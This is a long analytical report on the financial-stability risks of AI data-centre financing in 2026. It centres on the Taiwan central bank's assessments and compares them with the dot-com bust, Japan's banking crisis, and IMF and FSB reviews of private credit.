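Small credit cooperatives and regional banks failed first. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank, the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan and Nippon Credit Bank followed, as did Yamaichi Securities, one of Japan's four big brokers. Several of the surviving large banks merged into three groups. Companies and households repaid debt instead of borrowing and spending, and Japan went through years of deflation and slow growth. Taiwan's central bank partly blamed Japan's slowness in dealing with bad loans.

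The dot-com bust was worse for shareholders than for the economy. Internet companies with no profits had sold shares to the public, and some investors had bought them with borrowed money. The central bank described the valuations as a "price-to-dream ratio", a pun on the Chinese term for the price-earnings ratio. An investment of 100 dollars in the Nasdaq index at the end of 1997 was worth about 321 dollars on 10 March 2000 and 71 dollars on 9 October 2002. Yet the United States had only a mild recession, which the central bank attributes to banks having little exposure to the failed companies. Private investment in digital networks also continued, and those networks later carried the modern internet.

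From these cases, the central bank concluded that property busts do more damage than technology busts, though only one of the cases was a technology bust. The explanation is more convincing than the conclusion: property busts are destructive because banks lend so much against property. If so, whether banks are financing AI matters more than whether AI counts as technology.

Some AI financing also combines property and corporate lending, because Hyperion's bonds and the commercial-mortgage bonds behind other data centres are in effect property loans to technology companies.

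According to the central bank's table, specialist property companies in Japan borrowed heavily through shadow banks, which are lenders outside the ordinary banking system, to buy land. Japan's banks still got into trouble, even though these other lenders were involved.

### Share prices in 2000 and 2026

The central bank used three measures to compare the AI boom with the dot-com boom:

| | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
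|---|---|---|
| Rise in the Nasdaq | 221.5 percent (end of 1997 to 10 March 2000) | 116.4 percent (end of 2022 to 13 March 2026) |
| Nasdaq price-earnings ratio | 64.9 | 31.0 |
| Shiller ratio for the S&P 500 | 43.2 (March 2000) | 38.9 (March 2026) |

The AI boom had also lasted about a year longer. The gains work out at roughly 70 percent a year for the dot-com boom and 27 percent a year for the AI boom.

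A price-earnings ratio is a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. At 31.0, the Nasdaq's ratio was less than half its level in March 2000 and only a little above its average of 27.8 since 1997. However, that average is a lenient benchmark because it includes the high ratios of the dot-com years.

The Shiller ratio is much less reassuring, at 90 percent of its dot-com level (which the slides misdate to March 2020 instead of March 2000). The ratio covers a different index, the S&P 500, and divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over ten years to smooth out good and bad years. If a share costs 310 dollars and the company now earns 10 dollars a share but has averaged 8 dollars over the past decade, its ordinary ratio is 31 and its Shiller ratio is nearly 39.

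The ordinary ratio is the better guide if recent profits last, because the Shiller ratio includes years when the companies were much smaller and so makes their shares look too expensive. But if AI spending falls, the ordinary ratio makes shares look too cheap, particularly those of chipmakers that have helped their own customers buy from them. The central bank printed both ratios but discussed only the lower, ordinary one in its text.

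Neither ratio says much about a systemic crisis. The Nasdaq lost 78 percent of its value after March 2000 without one.

### Research on debt booms

The central bank reproduced a chart from BIS's *The distributional footprint of monetary policy* (2021) to show that debt makes recessions worse, but it misread the chart's units. It reported that output a year into a recession was about 0.03 percentage points lower if the recession had followed a build-up of debt. The chart shows an index on a scale from 0.94 to 1, so a gap of 0.03 is about 3 percent of output, a hundred times what the bank reported.

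In its text, the BIS puts the extra fall in output at 2.5 percent after two years, and unemployment at 12 percent higher. The unemployment chart also shows an index, so this probably means a rate of, say, 5.6 percent instead of 5, not a rise of 12 percentage points.

The BIS counted a recession as debt-related if the share of income that households and companies had been spending on interest and repayments was at least two percentage points above the country's average. These recessions were deeper than others, even when no financial crisis accompanied them. Ruling out a systemic crisis therefore doesn't rule out serious harm from heavy borrowing.

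The central bank also cited research on how often crises follow booms, and stressed the danger of household debt. One of the papers it cited, *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), gives at least as much reason to worry about company debt. It covers 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, and looks at years when debt had grown very fast over the previous three years (the top fifth of cases) and asset prices had also risen strongly (the top third). When company debt and share prices had both boomed, a banking crisis began within three years in 34 of 75 cases, or 45 percent. The figure was 37 percent for household debt and house prices, and about 7 percent in normal times.

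The United States had a share boom in March 2026, but AI borrowing alone was too small to meet the test for debt. Company debt would have to rise by about 9 percent of GDP in three years. In an economy of roughly 30 trillion dollars, that means 2.7 trillion dollars beyond the borrowing that keeps pace with growth. The technology bonds and private credit in the central bank's figures for 2025 came to 360 billion dollars, or 1.2 percent of GDP, and three such years would add less than 4 percent. AI borrowing therefore seems not to have brought the country close to the danger zone, though other companies' borrowing also counts and may have done so.

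Greenwood and colleagues also found that crises take time to develop. After a boom in company debt and shares, the chance of a crisis was 13 percent within one year and 45 percent within three. The withdrawals of early 2026 had not yet led to a banking crisis, but on this evidence that is only weak reassurance.

The best academic support for the central bank's view comes from another paper it cited in an earlier draft. In *Zombies at Large?*, Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues (2021) collected data on company debt in 17 advanced economies over 150 years. They found that booms in company debt were almost no help in predicting how bad the next recession would be. This held for the worst recessions as well as the average one, with or without a financial crisis. Booms in household debt, however, made recessions worse.

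They attribute this to company debts being easier to clear away. When a company cannot pay, its owners and lenders can both gain by agreeing to reduce the debt and keep the business running. If they fail to agree, a liquidator sells the assets for others to use. A bank has much less reason to forgive part of one family's mortgage, even if forgiving many would benefit the whole economy.

But Jordà and colleagues found that in countries where restructuring debt is slow or expensive, recoveries could be as sluggish as after a household debt boom. One obstacle they list is having many separate creditors, and AI companies are acquiring more creditors. A failed data centre might involve bondholders, a credit fund, a chip supplier that guaranteed the rent and a tenant with a right to leave. American bankruptcy courts are used to complicated cases, but few of these contracts had faced a default by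 March 2026.

The two papers can both be right because they address different questions. Greenwood and colleagues measured how often banking crises begin. In their data, a debt boom was a strong warning sign only when combined with a share boom, and growth in company debt by itself was a fairly weak one. Jordà and colleagues measured how much damage a recession does after companies have borrowed heavily.

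Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's research addresses the dot-com comparison. According to Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*, they found that share bubbles without a credit boom did not make recessions measurably worse, but those with one made recessions deeper and recoveries slower. Housing bubbles were worse still. They wrote, "What makes bubbles dangerous is the role of credit", as quoted in Macrosynergy's *The toxic combination of leverage and bubbles*.

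The three economists treat the dot-com boom as a share bubble without much debt, although the central bank counted debt among the dot-com companies' main sources of money. If they are right, the dot-com bust was mild partly because it involved little credit, and the more AI companies borrow, the less reassuring that precedent is. The central bank noted that AI companies' borrowing from non-banks and the bond market had recently grown.

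### Who pays when an SPV runs short

Hyperion only partly fits the claim that AI companies set up today's SPVs, because Blue Owl's funds own most of it. Who set up an SPV also matters less than who has to pay if it runs short of money.

Before 2008 such losses often fell on a bank, which might then have to cut its lending to other customers to protect its capital ratio. At Hyperion, Meta would bear much of the loss through its guarantee. Meta might then build fewer data centres, but it has no capital ratio to protect, so it would not have to call in anybody's loan. The central bank was right to emphasise this difference.

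Mortgage SPVs that relied on short-term notes could run out of money within months, whereas Hyperion's bondholders have lent for about 24 years. The central bank did not mention this difference, which is probably the best reason to think that an SPV like Hyperion's is safer than those of 2008.

The central bank's condition covers only non-banks that borrow from banks, but banks also lend directly to AI companies. The central bank itself listed bank loans among the ways AI companies raise money, and banks took part in CoreWeave's loan of July 2025. Each bank's share of that loan was probably manageable, but a full test would have to add up all such loans, and the central bank gave no total.

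### Bank money behind the non-bank lenders

The second step of the argument depends on whether non-bank lenders have borrowed heavily from banks. The central bank explained in a footnote that this is hard to tell because a fund may borrow, and the companies it lends to may borrow again through their own special-purpose vehicles. One failure can then set off others.

In a simple example, an SPV buys a data centre for 100 million dollars, with 20 million from its owner and 80 million from a credit fund. The fund borrowed 40 million of that from Bank A and raised the other 40 million from an investment firm, which had itself borrowed 20 million from Bank B. Banks therefore supplied 60 million of the 100 million dollars, although neither bank lent to an AI company.

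If the tenant leaves and the SPV has to sell the site, the losses fall as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Sale price | Owner loses | Investment firm loses | Bank B loses | Bank A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The example assumes that the investment firm has no other means of repaying Bank B. The banks are well protected, because neither loses money unless the site loses more than 40 percent of its value. Without the investment firm's loan, though, the site could lose 60 percent before a bank lost money. Bank A might not know that Bank B's loan exists.

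To support this view, the central bank noted that large American banks had promised 96 billion dollars to business development companies (BDCs) and private credit funds, or 4 percent of their commitments to non-banks.

That estimate predates the record borrowing of 2025 and leaves out loans to insurers, pension funds and other investors that buy AI debt, as well as banks' direct loans to SPVs. A share of bank lending is also the wrong measure for this condition, because it shows how much banks have at stake in private credit rather than how heavily the lenders to AI have borrowed. Measuring that would require data on the debts of the particular funds that hold AI loans.

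The central bank seems to have been undecided. Just after calling the 4 percent share low, it wrote that banks and private credit were still closely linked. It also said that non-banks disclose too little, which makes them hard to supervise. If supervisors cannot see how much these lenders have borrowed, the central bank cannot have known whether its condition was met.

Still, even if the partial figures are far too low, banks' losses would probably be small relative to their capital. If banks lent the whole 96 billion dollars, about 7 percent of their regulatory capital, and lost a fifth of it, the loss would be about 1.4 percent of that capital. If their true commitments were three times as large, it would be about 4 percent. Listed BDCs also borrow far less, relative to their assets, than banks do. In early 2026, the private credit funds in the data probably came close to meeting the central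 bank's condition. The central bank had not shown whether the other investors in AI debt met it.

Even if no lender had borrowed from a bank, the losses would spread beyond the circle of AI companies that invest in one another. According to the central bank's table, they would stay "only" within that circle, but its diagrams show pension funds buying the SPVs' debt. The losses would therefore reach people saving for retirement, which is bad for them but much less likely than bank losses to cut off credit to the economy.

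### Strong companies and weaker borrowers

The central bank had good grounds for calling the largest companies sound. It contrasted technology giants that have real revenue and spare cash with dot-com start-ups that were rapidly spending their investors' money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could all survive a bad investment in data centres.

However, the central bank judged the danger by the health of "technology giants and chip suppliers", a group that does not include CoreWeave, one of its two examples of SPV financing. Nor does it include OpenAI, which rents computing power from several of the giants. Both companies need new money to carry out their plans and would probably get into trouble long before Microsoft did.

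In the central bank's defence, the giants' financial strength does give some protection to the weaker companies' lenders. Any CoreWeave loan that depends on a contract with Microsoft has this protection, but the July 2025 loan does not, because the customer is OpenAI.

A second defence is that even CoreWeave's record loan of 8.5 billion dollars is small compared with the capital of the American banking system. The failure of one such company would hurt its lenders and alarm the market, but many would have to fail at once to threaten the banks. Simultaneous failures are the more worrying case, since most of these companies depend on the same demand for AI.

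The chip suppliers' health also depends on that demand and on their customers' ability to borrow. Their good results in March 2026 came partly from this borrowing, which makes them weaker evidence that the borrowing was safe. But a fall in Nvidia's profits would mostly hurt its shareholders, so this is a stronger objection to the claim that supply-chain risk was "relatively limited" than to the claim that a systemic crisis was unlikely.

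The central bank's judgement also describes conditions at the time, before most of the borrowing that might cause trouble had happened. In January 2026 the rating agency Moody's forecast at least 3 trillion dollars of data centre investment over the next five years and said that construction was still at an early stage. The central bank quoted this forecast near the start of its paper but did not consider what it meant for the conclusion.

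### Chips and fibre-optic cable

The central bank hoped that today's investment would leave something useful behind, as investment before the dot-com bust had. Much of the cable that was surplus in 2000 could stay unused in the ground until enough households were online.

AI chips lose value too quickly to sit unused for that long. Meta's accounts imply a useful life of just under six years for its servers and network equipment. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and demand arrives five years late, only about 17 percent of the original value is left.

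The chips also make up most of the cost. Hyperion's buildings and long-lived equipment cost about 13.5 billion dollars a gigawatt, while the December paper estimates 50 billion a gigawatt including chips and land. Although these figures come from different sources, only around a quarter of the money seems to go into things that could outlast a long slump.

That quarter is still valuable because a site with a building, cooling and a large power connection can take new chips later, and power connections are slow to obtain. The chips' short lives also help, because surplus chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas a surplus of cable can hold down prices for much longer. Companies that overbuilt would also keep the models and software they had developed.

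The central bank expected AI to raise productivity in the long run, and noted that some researchers put the gains above those of the internet in 2000. That may well be right, but long-run productivity gains are weak evidence of financial stability. Many of the people who financed the networks of the dot-com years lost their money, even though the networks were useful to the public.

### What the central bank said it would watch

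The central bank's most specific promise was to monitor whether private credit funds and other non-banks were borrowing heavily from banks, which could spread their risks to the banking system. Its conclusion that a systemic crisis was unlikely depends on the extent of this borrowing. The bank also listed withdrawal pressure, the lack of information about non-banks, and the chance that a shortage of private credit would slow the building of data centres.

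The central bank raised other concerns when it compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom. AI companies owned shares in one another in complicated ways, their varied sources of money made their finances harder to follow, data centres needed a great deal of electricity, and AI applications and the businesses built on them were not yet mature. Two days after the paper came out, Focus Taiwan's *Central bank warns of Middle East risks but upbeat on AI-driven growth* (2026) reported that the bank still considered it uncertain whether the cloud companies could profit from their heavy investment.

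On 30 March, Governor Yang Chin-long presented the central bank's regular report to a committee of Taiwan's legislature. It included a warning, compiled from the views of international institutions and the press, that AI investment could turn out to be a bubble if the economic benefits disappointed. Asset prices would then fall, people who felt poorer would spend less, and global demand and financial stability could suffer.

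The 19 March paper mentioned only in passing that share prices might fall if AI profits slowed. Yang's report described how such a fall could affect the wider economy. Shareholders can cut their spending after a crash even if every loan is repaid and no bank has lent to an AI company or a credit fund.

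## May to December 2026: the central bank's later warnings and Taiwan's exposure

On 29 May 2026, ten weeks after its March paper, the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) published its yearly Financial Stability Report, which reviews risks to Taiwan's financial system. The bank reused much of the March material on AI financing but was less reassuring about where losses could end up.

One section of the report is titled, in rough translation, "High AI valuations and opaque circular deals may add potential systemic risk". The bank explained that when suppliers, customers, shareholders and lenders overlap, investors find it hard to tell who owns an AI company and what it is worth. A separate box covers AI financing in more detail. The bank wrote it to make market participants more alert to risks, whereas it had offered the March paper only for the public's reference.

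| | March paper | May report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the AI supply chain | relatively limited | still controllable |
| Investors' losses | would stay among AI companies and their investors, if non-banks had not borrowed heavily from banks | could spread through the financial network to the whole market |
| Systemic crisis | not expected | no forecast |
| Comparison of AI financing with 2008 | should not be equated directly | none |

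In the box, the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) described one scenario in which losses could spread. In this scenario, AI companies are slow to turn their products into profits, share prices fall, and off-balance-sheet borrowing makes the fall worse. Investors in AI, including non-bank lenders, then lose money, which could affect the stability of the whole financial system. The March paper does not strictly contradict this, because its conclusion depended on how much non-banks had borrowed. But someone who read in March that losses would stay "only" within the AI circle could reasonably think the bank had changed its mind.

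The bank applied the phrase "still controllable" only to the supply chain. It again based this judgement on the sound finances of the technology giants and chip suppliers, and added that their borrowing needed watching as investment grew.

The bank had also become more critical of circular deals. In December 2025 it had presented them as close cooperation that sped up construction. In May it wrote that some of the companies' revenue came from money circulating within the industry rather than from final demand for AI, so their accounts might misrepresent how much cash they could earn. It added that trouble at any key company could set off a chain reaction.

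In another box, on non-bank lenders worldwide, the bank repeated its March point that they disclose too little. Non-banks hold about 51 percent of the world's financial assets, and regulators struggle to judge how much systemic risk is building up because they know so little about non-banks' borrowing.

The bank also listed the private credit withdrawals of early 2026 among recent financial upheavals that non-banks caused, along with the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 and British pension funds' bond sales in 2022. It named Blackstone as one of the firms that had limited withdrawals, although Blackstone's BCRED fund met every request in the first quarter.

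People who read only the English material would have missed all this, because neither the press release, *The Bank Releases Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026), nor the attached *Executive Summary* mentions circular deals or private credit. Both list wars, American trade policy, other countries' interest rates, China's weak economy and climate change as the main uncertainties, and both conclude that Taiwan's financial system "remained stable". The central bank promised the full English edition by the end of August.

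### Yang's account of the report

On 9 July Governor Yang Chin-long answered questions from the legislature's finance committee. "We do have concerns about the possibility of an AI bubble," he said, as quoted in The Standard's *Taiwan central bank chief warns of AI bubble risk*. FTV News' *June inflation hits 17-month high as CPI rises 2.6% from 2026* (2026) reports that he did not think AI was in a bubble. Yang thought the demand for AI was genuine but worried about excessive borrowing.

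The reports differ more on whose borrowing the central bank chief meant. A Reuters story carried by The Standard describes his concern about technology companies that borrow aggressively to pay for speculative investment, while The Next Web's *Taiwan's central bank chief urges caution on leverage* describes concern about households that borrow to buy shares. He probably discussed both at the hearing.

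The Next Web also reports that Yang was asked why the Financial Stability Report mentioned fast-growing AI financing. He replied that the references drew on analysis by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) rather than on the central bank's own assessment.

This is only partly right, because the section on valuations and circular deals does cite the IMF, mostly on American share prices. Washinmura's *Increased Volatility in US Stocks Reflects Growing Concerns Over AI Profitability* (2026) gives one of the figures, that seven technology companies make up 33 percent of the S&P 500. The bank also cites the IMF on the difficulty of valuing companies that own shares in one another. The footnote comes just before the words about systemic risk, so it is unclear whether that warning is the IMF's or the central bank's.

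The bank took the box's figures on the growth of AI financing from Reuters and said it had compiled the box's diagram of circular deals itself. None of the box's notes cites the IMF, and the warning that losses could spread to the whole market has no citation.

Yang had a stronger case if he meant that the central bank had not tested the danger for itself. The box combines press reports, an outside spending forecast and the bank's March material, but does not estimate possible losses. Still, the bank chose the material and wrote the conclusions. Yang had also attributed his March warning of a bubble to others.

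### From how AI is funded to whether it pays

The Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) did not discuss AI financing in its papers for the June board meeting. Its slides of 18 June included housing credit, American tariffs, stablecoins and the balance between Taiwan's industries.

The bank discussed AI again on 17 September, in material on how the technology affects the economy and financial stability. It said the effect on financial markets will depend on whether companies make money from AI (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan central bank warns market stability hinges on AI monetization*). It urged Taiwanese companies to adopt AI faster. It also expected wider use to raise productivity and eventually reduce inflation (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *AI-driven inflation manageable*).

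Profitability is a more basic question than who has lent to whom, because a data centre with paying users can repay its lenders even if its financing is complicated. But a company that would eventually earn plenty can still fail if a loan falls due too early, and lenders who have borrowed heavily themselves are less able to wait for repayment.

The advice to Taiwanese companies may help their productivity, but it can do little for financial stability because Taiwan is too small a market to determine whether American cloud companies earn back their investment.

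### Private credit held in Taiwan

After several foreign funds limited withdrawals, Taiwan's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), reported how much money bank clients had in private funds. Ten banks had sold NT$12.979 billion of offshore funds not approved for general sale, according to Washinmura's *FSC* (2026), which carries the regulator's statement of 7 April. Private debt funds, which include private credit funds, made up NT$4.868 billion (about US$150 million) of this. The rest was in infrastructure, property, private equity and other funds.

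Wealthy individuals held NT$7.38 billion of the total, or 0.32 percent of the assets banks managed for such clients. That percentage covers every type of private fund, so the share in private debt alone must be smaller. Offshore clients held the other NT$5.6 billion. One product that banks had sold them, worth about NT$250 million, had defaulted by the end of February. If it was a private debt fund, it made up about 5 percent of the private debt total.

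The FSC also said that Taiwan's banks do not invest in private debt funds. They could still lend to such funds, however. At the end of March, Taiwanese banks had claims of US$702.6 billion on borrowers abroad, including US$209.01 billion on the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. remains top debtor of Taiwan's banks for 43rd straight quarter* (2026). The total rose by 2.5 percent in three months because the banks lent more to the "non-bank private sector", a category that can include both credit funds and ordinary companies.

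The figures by country are not much help in identifying loans to funds. They assign each loan to the country of the first borrower. If a Taiwanese bank lends to a Luxembourg fund that lends the money to an American data centre, the loan counts as a claim on Luxembourg. Many investment funds are legally based in Luxembourg, which was the banks' second-largest exposure, at 51.71 billion dollars. Some of that may well be lending to funds, but the figures don't show how much.

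The FSC's count covers only what banks sold to clients, so it leaves a larger gap by omitting insurers' holdings. Taiwan's life insurers invest heavily in foreign bonds and could hold AI companies' debt in several forms. They would also be less able than the banks to absorb a loss. Their profits and capital ratios fell in 2025, while banks made record profits.

On the available figures, Taiwan's direct exposure to private credit through wealthy clients is tiny, and its exposure through banks and insurers is uncertain. A shortage of private credit in America would probably affect Taiwan mainly by reducing orders for chips and servers.

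### Exports

In March 2026, Taiwan exported 39.73 billion US dollars of information, communications and audiovisual products, a category that includes servers, and 25.24 billion dollars of electronic components, mainly chips. Both were monthly records, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2026). A 1 percent drop in these exports that month would have been about 650 million dollars, more than four times the total in the private debt funds the regulator counted.

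Not all of these products are for AI, and sales overstate what Taiwan earns because exported servers contain memory and other parts from abroad. The export volume of goods and services rose by 35.25 percent in the year to the first quarter, while imports rose by 27.07 percent, partly because manufacturers bought more materials and equipment. When orders fall, foreign suppliers therefore bear some of the loss.

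Growth can disappear even if sales do not fall. Suppose AI exports contribute 20 to an economy of 100, and that contribution grows by 35 percent in a year. This makes the economy 7 percent larger. If orders then stay at the new level, AI exports add nothing to the next year's growth.

The central bank's forecasts show how quickly the boom was changing the economy. In June it raised its 2026 growth forecast to 9.45 percent because of strong exports, according to Focus Taiwan's *Central bank raises GDP growth forecast, leaves credit controls unchanged* (2026). By September the bank expected 11.48 percent.

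Some critics feared a case of "Dutch disease", in which one booming export industry pushes up the currency and costs, harming other industries. The central bank rejected the comparison in June, saying that exports from traditional industries had begun to recover, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears* (2026). In its slides, the bank added that Taiwan had built up its place in the AI supply chain over many years, and that traditional manufacturers were also growing more slowly in Japan and South Korea.

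That is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI is crowding out other industries, but it does little to address the worry about a fall in AI orders. The recovery of traditional exports matters more for that worry. A steelmaker with growing sales can hire some of the workers a server factory lets go, but only a very large recovery would replace tens of billions of dollars of exports a month.

### Shares, foreign investors and the currency

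Taiwan's main share index, the Taiex, rose 25.73 percent in 2025 and another 59 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *FSC closely monitors growing personal loans amid equity boom* (2026). It roughly doubled in less than 18 months. The Next Web reports that the index reached a record 46,459 points on 3 June and depends above all on the chipmaker TSMC. In the May report, the central bank warned that because money was concentrated in a few AI companies, any downturn in their industry would affect the whole market more.

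Share prices would probably fall before exports did. Investors can sell on the day a cloud company cuts its spending plans, while factories still have months of orders to fill.

Foreign investors own a large part of the market. At the end of May they held a record 1.896 trillion US dollars of Taiwanese assets, according to Focus Taiwan, which misprinted the figure as billions. That was more than three times the central bank's foreign exchange reserves of 605.07 billion dollars, and the bank warned in the May report that this ratio had risen.

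The comparison overstates the risk. Foreign investors who sell in a crash get the lower price. If their holdings lost 30 percent of their value and they then sold a tenth of them, they would take out about 133 billion dollars, or 22 percent of the reserves. The central bank would not have to supply all those dollars, since it can let the Taiwan dollar fall. Yang calls this the "willow theory", because the currency bends with the wind.

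By 9 July, net sales by foreign investors and a strong US dollar had pushed the exchange rate past NT$32 to the US dollar. In the autumn, the central bank reported that foreign money was leaving on a large scale and that it had intervened to steady the currency, according to SETN's article on share trading and demand for funds, *台股交投熱絡！央行：資金需求上揚 M2年增率6.62%逼近年底高點*. These outflows partly tested Taiwan's exposure to foreign investors withdrawing their money, but the economy was growing fast and AI orders were still strong. Similar outflows would be harder to manage if orders were also falling.

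A weaker Taiwan dollar helps exporters that have costs in Taiwan. A sale of 100 US dollars brings in NT$3,200 at an exchange rate of 32, compared with NT$3,000 at 30. But it hurts companies that owe US dollars. The central bank reported in May that listed companies' foreign-currency debts had risen sharply relative to shareholders' equity in 2025, as the companies expanded abroad. A chipmaker with dollar sales can repay dollar debts easily while orders last, but it would struggle if its orders and the Taiwan dollar fell together.

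### Households that borrow to buy shares

Taiwanese commentators talk of "four loans under one roof": a mortgage, a car loan, an unsecured personal loan and a margin loan, which is borrowing from a broker with shares as collateral. Some investors use all four to buy shares.

In the year to May 2026, mortgages grew by NT$483 billion, unsecured loans by NT$75.8 billion and car loans by NT$17.5 billion. The FSC attributed this largely to a stronger economy and found no irregularities. The figures don't show how much of the money went into shares. Most of the mortgages presumably paid for homes, but it is less clear what the unsecured loans were used for.

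Since a credit card crisis in 2005 and 2006, Taiwan has limited a person's unsecured bank loans to 22 times average monthly income. A worker earning NT$60,000 a month could therefore borrow NT$1.32 million, add NT$680,000 of savings and buy NT$2 million of shares. If the shares then fell by 37 percent, enough to take the Taiex from its late-June level back to where it started 2026, they would be worth NT$1.26 million. The worker would have lost all the savings and would still owe NT$60,000 after selling the shares.

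The bank that made this loan has no claim on the shares and does not sell them. The worker can keep repaying the loan from salary and hope the shares recover. With a margin loan, the broker would ask for more cash as prices fell and sell the shares if the worker couldn't provide it. Many such sales at once push prices down further, which triggers more sales. The 22-month limit excludes mortgages and margin loans, so a household can stay within it and still owe far more.

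Banks can demand early repayment if they discover that a customer has used a loan for something other than the agreed purpose. This discourages people from taking out a loan to renovate a kitchen, for example, and using it to buy shares. In a crash, though, banks that demanded repayment could force customers to sell their shares after prices have fallen.

Bad loans still look manageable for the banking system. They came to NT$68.49 billion in April, or 0.15 percent of all loans, which implies total lending of about NT$46 trillion. If borrowers defaulted on a fifth of the past year's increase in unsecured loans, bad loans would rise by about NT$15 billion and the ratio would rise to about 0.18 percent. Some older loans would also default, and some borrowers would lose their jobs in a slump, but the ratio could reach several times its current level and still be low.

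This supports Yang's view in July that household borrowing was far from a systemic risk. The households would still lose their savings, though, and would probably spend less at the same time as exporters were losing orders.

Banks may also depend on the AI boom by borrowing from TSMC. When a legislator asked Yang about this borrowing in June, he said he had heard of it and found it puzzling, and he attributed it to the company's bargaining power, according to Washinmura's *Banks Borrowing from TSMC* (2026). If the borrowing is substantial, some banks rely for cash on a company whose income would fall in an AI slump. However, TSMC has large reserves and would not necessarily want its money back.

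### What the authorities changed

Taiwan's authorities responded mostly with warnings and monitoring. In the May report, the central bank pledged to keep watching the AI industry and to share its research with other agencies through a joint group on financial supervision. Yang asked investors not to borrow excessively but proposed no new limits on margin loans. In June, the FSC kept its existing rules on personal loans and promised more reviews of loan quality.

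The central bank loosened its limits on housing loans in March and again in September because mortgages had become a smaller share of bank lending. It left them unchanged in June. The limits don't apply to loans for buying shares, but the March change lets the buyer of a second home worth NT$20 million put down NT$8 million instead of NT$10 million and invest the difference in the stock market.

Taiwan's central bank kept its main interest rate at 2 percent on 17 September, for the tenth meeting in a row, although two directors disagreed. The US Federal Reserve had just raised its rate, and the European Central Bank had done so twice in 2026. Yang nevertheless called Taiwan's policy "slightly tight", according to *央行理監事會》通膨連4月破「警戒線」 利率未動也稱緊縮* (黃, 2026), an article on the decision and inflation. He argued that the central bank had restrained the amount of money in the banking system instead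 of raising interest rates.

The evidence for this is mixed. On 3 June, banks bought fewer of the central bank's 364-day certificates than it offered, for the first time in four years. The central bank sells these certificates to soak up banks' spare cash, so weak demand suggests that cash was scarce. Many observers blamed margin trading, while Yang pointed to the tax season and the AI boom, among other causes. But by the autumn M2, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits, was growing by 6.62 percent a year, which the central bank considered rather high. A rate of 2 percent was also no higher than the 2.03 percent inflation the central bank forecast for 2026.

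The central bank had given its main reason for caution on 5 June, as reported in CNA's *央行：AI熱潮引發K型經濟 3面向影響令利率工具受限* (2026). AI had produced a "K-shaped" economy, in which technology companies grow quickly and other industries lag. A higher interest rate would apply to both groups. It might do little to slow a chipmaker with plenty of cash, but it would hurt a struggling machine-tool firm that depends on bank loans. The bank concluded that it might also need more targeted measures.

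Limits on borrowing to buy shares would be one such measure, but in the spring brokers asked the FSC to loosen them. The brokers wanted to lend up to six times their net worth to investors, instead of four. On 7 May the FSC's chairman, Peng Jin-long, said that the limit could be reviewed but that the regulator also had to consider risk, according to Washinmura's *Securities Firms Hope for Relaxed Credit Limits* (2026).

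## April to December 2026: what other authorities concluded

In the spring of 2026, most authorities outside Taiwan that examined AI financing and private credit agreed with the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) that the danger to the financial system as a whole was limited. By October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed a fall in AI-related asset prices among the three main risks to financial stability.

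### The IMF in April

The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), the opening chapter of its April stability report, deals mostly with war, government debt and hedge funds. The IMF ranked private credit among the weaknesses that were growing but perhaps less urgent. It thought that AI investment could slow sharply if the war continued, but that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently".

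In the IMF's analysis, AI affects the wider market mainly through circular deals. The IMF modelled the shares of seven companies at the centre of these deals, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Adjusted for general market movements, the shares gained about 12 percent between early September and the end of December 2025. The IMF attributed 7 percentage points of that gain to the shares moving more closely together. In its simulations, closer links raise returns in good times and deepen the fall after bad news. However, the seven companies also depend on the same demand for AI, so their shares might have moved together without any circular deals.

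The IMF also considered what would happen if chips and other equipment wore out sooner than companies assume. Ten large technology companies, three of them Chinese, own fixed assets worth 46 percent of their yearly revenue and write them off over about seven years, which costs them roughly 6.6 percent of revenue a year. If the assets lasted three years, the cost would be about 15.3 percent. The IMF estimated that operating profit margins would then fall by more than 9 percentage points, and that the companies' debt would rise from 800 billion dollars to over 1 trillion if they borrowed to replace the equipment. It called this a business risk rather than an immediate threat to financial stability.

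The IMF tested how long a group of semi-liquid private credit funds could keep paying withdrawals of 5 percent a quarter. Under mild stress they lasted nine to 11 quarters. Under a moderate shock, in which they could not raise new loans against their assets, they lasted five to seven. They would run out of money much sooner if they could not refinance their unsecured debt and their borrowers drew on credit lines at the same time. The IMF expects a limited effect on the financial system mainly because semi-liquid funds hold only about a fifth of direct loans to companies.

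### The Financial Stability Board in May

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reviewed private credit in May. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) gives a total of about 220 billion dollars in used and unused bank credit lines to private credit funds, based on data from FSB members. Commercial data suggest more than twice as much. Both amounts are small compared with banks' assets and capital. Taiwan did not supply data, so the members' total excludes lending by Taiwanese banks.

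AI companies and related businesses accounted for 34 percent of private credit deals in 2025, up from an average of 17 percent over the previous five years. The FSB cited a projection from Morgan Stanley and the Bank of England that private credit would supply 800 billion of the 2.9 trillion dollars needed for AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028. It said lenders could lose money if a shortage of electricity delayed or stopped data centres, or if companies built more of them than their users needed.

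The FSB had no stress test of its own, but it studied the collapses in late 2025 of First Brands, a maker of car parts, and Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with poor credit records. Some banks were exposed to such failures in several ways, because they had lent to the companies directly, to private credit funds that had also lent to the companies, and to other investors with money at stake. The creditors came from 11 jurisdictions. Off-balance-sheet financing made it hard for individual lenders to work out how much some of the companies owed in total, and fraud also appears to have played a part.

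Neither company had anything to do with AI, and markets absorbed the losses quickly. The cases are therefore better evidence that lenders can overlook a borrower's other debts than that one failure will cause others. The FSB reported no system-wide stress, but noted that private credit had never been through a long downturn at its current size.

### The European Central Bank's scenario

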